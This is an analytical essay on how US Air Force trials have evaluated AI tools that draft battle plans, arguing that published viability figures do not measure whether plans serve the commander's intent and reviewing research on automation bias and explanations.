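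### Ten plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force runs a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams build planning tools in a sprint, and military operators work on simulated problems with and without the tools. In DASH-2, held in July 2025, the tools had to identify which available weapon systems best suited a given target.

A general told reporters at a conference that human staff produced three COAs in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The tools were about 400 times faster per plan, but the general said their plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as not allowing for the kind of sensor that the weather required. He expected error rates to fall once developers had more than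 two weeks to build in the relevant factors.

The Air Force's official account is more favorable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

Both accounts can be true, because people also make bad plans when they have only 16 minutes. Even if the tools' error rate matches the human one, it is still a problem because they produce so many more plans. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30% of those were invalid, a staff would have about 90 bad plans for each problem, compared with about one if people wrote three plans at the same error rate.

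An officer won't read 300 plans and will see only those the software ranks near the top. Col. John Ohlund, the trial's director, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the tools could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. This ranking depended on reading the intent correctly more than anything else in DASH-2 did, but the Air Force has published no figure for how well it worked. If a tool took "secure the bridge" to mean "close it", the plan that gets the evacuees across could be ranked 140th, where no one would see it, even though the statistics would count it as viable.

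### What does 97% viable mean?

In DASH-3, later in 2025, American, Canadian and British operators worked on harder problems that required a sequence of actions. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools took less than a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

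The 97% figure is for the best of seven teams' tools, and the Air Force hasn't published figures for the others. Picking the winner after the test exaggerates how good it is. If all seven tools had a true rate of 85% and each submitted 30 plans, the best would score about 93% on average by luck alone. The gap between the best tool and the human operators is probably too large to be due to luck alone, but a staff that bought one of the other tools shouldn't expect 97%.

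The 48% is also a poor estimate of what an experienced staff can do. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organizers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual data.

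Weather was largely missing from the simulation software, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH-2's one published example of a subtle error involved weather, so the 97% figure isn't evidence that developers have fixed that kind of mistake.

The most important caveat for validation is that the trial may be weak evidence of how well the winning tool could read an order by itself. People and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages that ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of weapon statistics. But Ohlund said the company behind the 97% tool had "normalized all the data" and "translated all the narratives". If those narratives included the intent statement, the company's staff may have done much of the interpreting before the tool started to plan.

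Henley writes that these plans are meant to align actions with the commander's intent, but the published measure is viability and tactical validity. The public accounts don't explain how plans were scored. Evaluators may have rejected some for ignoring the mission, in which case the 97% partly reflects whether plans served the commander's purpose. But by the ordinary meaning of the word, closing the bridge is viable even if it leaves the evacuees behind, so an aid could score 97% on a hundred plans that all do this.

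A separate score for intent would fix this. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a separate assessment of "alignment", meaning how well a system's behavior fits the goals and limits that commanders set. It suggests structured scenario tests with a pass mark, but says that complete assurance is arguably impossible. A report that 97% of an aid's plans were viable and 60% matched the intent would be very useful to a commander. Given only the first number, the commander may assume that the second is also high.

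### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools together in a trial called MASH, the "multi-decision" version of DASH. The first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the capabilities for each action, and the third built a full COA around each choice (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). One captain said that a tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could complete five or six. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

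Linking tools makes a misreading harder to trace. If the first tool picks the wrong kind of action, the other two may still produce a competent plan for it. If each of the three tools were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only 86% of the time. Officers who checked only the last step could still find nearly every plan viable.

The setup could also make it easier to check one AI against another. The Air Force Research Laboratory built software that lets different companies' tools exchange data, so a staff could compare the outputs of two companies' versions of the first tool before developing either into a full plan.

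Operators in MASH acted as "expert evaluators" while the developers sat behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. This works well for improving a tool, but it is a poor way to measure one because the evaluators are judging something they helped to shape. The laboratory's lead for the trial reported a remarkable rise in the volume and quality of the plans submitted in the second week, but by then the operators had also had a week of practice.

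The latest DASH trial, which the Air Force reported in September 2026, came closer to testing intent. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the scenarios included real-time changes to the rules of engagement, and the organizers are moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A sudden rule change closely resembles a situation report probe, and would become one if a commander recorded the acceptable responses beforehand. Operators and developers could see measurements of the decision process during the trial, but the official account gives no figures for the quality of the plans.

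| Trial | Published speed | Published quality | Match with intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Ten plans in 8 seconds; staff made three in 16 minutes | "On par" with humans | No figure |
| DASH-3, late 2025 | Under a minute; staff took 19 minutes | Best tool 97%, humans 48% | No figure |
| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No figure | No figure |
| DASH, reported September 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

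### A simulated enemy that adapts

Many simulations test a plan against an enemy that follows a fixed script, which can make a fragile plan look strong. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a planning system with a tougher test. Several AI agents turn a commander's written intent into a plan, and a simulator runs the plan many times because chance affects each run. The planning side has to follow its plan exactly, so it can't make up for a bad plan by improvising. The opponent predicts where the most important units are heading and changes its defense to meet them.

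In the paper's main result, IFPV raised mission success from 72% to 86% of runs and cut average losses from 2.28 vehicles or aircraft to 1.33, compared with a single language model that wrote the plan in one step. Relative to that model, success rose by 19.4% and losses fell by 41.7%.

Both figures come from runs against a simpler opponent called No_Brain, which the researchers used instead of the adaptive one so that the opponent's behavior would not distort the comparison. Against the adaptive opponent, IFPV's planner succeeded in 61% of runs and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 49%. That is still a clear lead, but the 86% figure overstates how well the planner does against an enemy that reacts.

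The adaptive opponent seems to be a somewhat harder test. The researchers ran four other models' plans against both opponents at two levels of difficulty. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and difficulty, the plans succeeded 34% of the time against No_Brain and 28.5% against the adaptive opponent.

The evaluation did not separately test whether the system had understood the commander's intent. Success always meant destroying the enemy's main target, so a planner that ignored the intent and always attacked that target would have scored just as well. One step in the system is supposed to rate how consistent each possible route is with the intent, but the paper reports no results for that rating. Giving the system a different purpose on the same map would have been a simple test.

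An adaptive enemy could even make a plan based on a misreading look better. In the earlier example, a closed bridge survived the night 98% of the time and an open one 90%. A simulated saboteur who learned to hide among the evacuees might cut the open bridge's survival rate to 75% and barely affect the closed one's. A thousand runs would then give the staff strong evidence that closing the bridge protects it better, but closing it would leave 600 people on the wrong bank.

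Other evaluation schemes have the same gap. Park and colleagues would compare courses of action on probability of success, expected damage and reliability. They also want the software to show commanders when a plan's advantages and disadvantages appear, phase by phase. This would help an officer understand a result, but the probability of success still depends on what the designers counted as success.

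*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) includes humanitarian evacuations among its test scenarios. It scores plans on features such as clarity of the objective, supply and management of risk, and checks them separately with a wargame. It describes both the scoring and the wargame check as intentionally limited. The closed-bridge plan would score well on clarity because its objective is very clear.

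Simulations can still expose a misreading if they report what happened as well as a score. A list of where everyone is at 06:00 would include 600 evacuees on the near bank, and an officer would see the problem within seconds. But the simulation must track the evacuees even if the aid's goal leaves them out, so the people who set it up should use the commander's order to decide what to track, without looking at the aid's version of the problem.

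### Thirty minutes for ten plans

If an officer spends three minutes on each of ten plans, the review takes 30 minutes, a third of the time available to a battalion with ninety minutes to plan. The DASH-2 tools generated ten plans in eight seconds, and the human staff needed only 16 minutes to write three of their own. At three minutes each, the 6,000 solutions that one DASH-2 tool produced in an hour would take 300 hours to review.

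Three minutes is an assumption, and catching an error such as the wrong sensor for the weather would probably take longer. Several officers could share the work, but then none of them would have compared all ten plans. Reviewers would be tempted to read only the top two and trust the ranking for the rest.

Checking the purpose first would save time. An officer can look up where the evacuees end up in perhaps 20 seconds per plan, or just over three minutes for all ten. If three plans get them across, a full review of those three takes another nine minutes, for a total of about 12. The officer can check viability afterward, because there is no point in finding the right sensor for a plan the commander would never want.

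Asking the aid for ten plans also gives less protection than it seems to. If the aid has misread the goal, all ten plans may share the mistake and differ only in details such as where the barriers go. A reviewer who compares them with one another will only find the best way to close the bridge. The quick check would reject all ten, so the staff would know to correct the goal and start again.

### Do officers defer to the machine?

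Reviewers also need to be willing to reject what they read. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether they were friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion and the participant could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had supposedly undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

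The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the public. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI made little difference to the cadets. Neither factor affected how often the public switched. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust is better calibrated and suggest that their training may be the reason, but acknowledge that they can't prove this.

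A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference, and possibly most of it, is that the cadets were better at recognizing aircraft. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52%, about what guessing would achieve. People who don't know the answer have good reason to take advice. The two surveys also took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025.

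Even if the cadets are well calibrated, their trust depends on how the adviser is described. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than the other, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct. The participants couldn't have known this. Trusting a tested system more is normally sensible, but the same habit could mislead officers who use a planning aid. If they hear that an aid's plans are 97% viable, they may also trust its reading of the intent more, even though the test didn't measure that.

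Reviewers may get worse at catching misreadings as planning aids improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people missed more machine errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an aid is right 97% of the time, a reviewer sees about one bad plan in 33 and gets little practice at finding errors.

Too much distrust is also dangerous. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft. A staff that rejects good plans loses the time it hoped to save and may replace those plans with worse ones.

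### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

The usual remedy is to have the aid explain its recommendations. Early results were encouraging. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, with a recommendation from software that was right 75% of the time. They used the software more accurately when they were shown how it had reached its recommendation, but not when they were shown its confidence level.

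Newer experiments suggest that explanations mainly help people accept good advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments using a similar task, with 73 and 88 students. The software was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, it had either missed a relevant factor, such as rain on a vehicle's route, or miscalculated its effect. The fuller explanation included a graph of the software's calculations, so a careful reader could notice that rain was on the map but missing from the graph.

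In the first experiment, people accepted correct recommendations 92% of the time with the fuller explanation and 88% with the basic one. They were slightly worse at rejecting incorrect recommendations with the fuller explanation, though that difference could easily be chance. The fuller explanation also made them more inclined to agree with the software in general. In the researchers' combined analysis of their work on this task, fuller explanations did improve overall accuracy. But since most of the advice is correct, overall accuracy can rise even if people catch no more of the errors.

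When they could choose, people asked for the fuller explanation on only 41% of missions, although it was free. In the first experiment, they asked for it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not reliably more often when a mistake would cost them more money. This makes people less likely to catch a misreading of an order that looks simple, such as an order to secure a bridge.

The experiments also tested only verification, meaning whether participants could check a calculation. Every mission came with a written mission statement to make the task look realistic, but the statement had no bearing on the right answer, so participants could ignore the mission's purpose and still get a perfect score. The results therefore can't show whether explanations help people notice that a calculation serves the wrong goal.

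*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a similar pattern with an aid that recommended one of two maneuvers. When the aid was wrong, people followed its recommendation 60.6% of the time if they saw an explanation and 51.3% of the time if they didn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Given the margins of error, the explanation could have raised compliance with bad advice by as much as 26 percentage points or lowered it by about 8, so a large benefit looks unlikely.

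Across both groups, people followed the aid 56.6% of the time when it was wrong and 75.3% when it was right, so they were noticing some of its errors. If 30% of an aid's plans were bad and a reviewer approved good and bad plans at those rates, about 24% of the approved plans would still be bad, so the review would remove little of the risk. Officers reviewing plans in their own field should do better, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

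One idea is to withhold the recommendation until people have studied the facts themselves. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the effect of extra information from that of the recommendation. People seemed to examine the information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. More information also made people faster and more trusting. Hiding the aid's plan therefore may not improve judgment. Having a commander write down a few unacceptable outcomes before reading the plan takes less effort, and it may work better because the commander already knows what those outcomes are.

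Expert review has done well when the question was whether a plan would work. In the *IFPV* paper, human experts ranked seven plans, and their order matched the simulation's except that they swapped the top two. A language model placed only three of the seven where the simulation did. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that experienced people can judge a plan on paper quite well when everybody agrees on the goal.

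### Is the operators' growing trust warranted?

Operators in the DASH trials came to trust the tools more as they used them. A lieutenant who was skeptical before DASH-3 said some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation, and that this increased her trust. In DASH-2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident. One participant in that trial said the tools sometimes produced inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message.

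There is a fairly strong, though limited, case for trusting the tools more. The best tool produced far more workable plans than stressed operators did on the same unfamiliar problems. The operators also used the tools as a starting point and changed what they didn't like, as the Air Force wants them to. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) treats trust as necessary to the Air Force's plans and reports that making people comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

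Others worry that officers will stop thinking critically. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force Lt. Col. Patricia Brennan credits AI with speeding up American targeting in the 2026 war but argues that analysts must still know when to question its recommendations. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop judgment by using it, so officers who regularly defer to AI will gradually lose the ability to overrule it. They recommend that military academies have officers write down the reasoning behind their decisions and practice challenging the AI's recommendations.

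Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also write that people accept automated recommendations 60–80% of the time even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. That figure is second-hand and surely varies with the task. The 56.6% in the maneuver experiment is just below that range, while the West Point cadets seldom changed their answers. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's long-term argument is plausible, but testing it would mean following officers' careers for years, and the DASH trials lasted only weeks.

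The operators have better reason to trust the aid to produce a workable plan than to trust it to follow the commander's intent. If a plan sends an aircraft without enough fuel, the simulation shows the failure and the operator learns to be careful. But a workable plan that serves the wrong purpose succeeds in the simulation, so the operator will trust the aid more when they should trust it less, unless the commander looks at the result and objects. The lieutenant's "80% solution" is a fine starting point if the missing 20% is detail, but not if it is something essential to the mission, such as the evacuees.

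Researchers could test how well reviewers catch a misreading by planting one. Each reviewer could get ten workable plans, one of which serves the wrong purpose. Half the reviewers could write down what would count as failure before reading any plans. If writing this down raised the share who caught the planted plan from 50% to 70%, a trial would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of officers, but planting several wrong plans for each reviewer would reduce the number. At three minutes per plan, each officer would spend half an hour.
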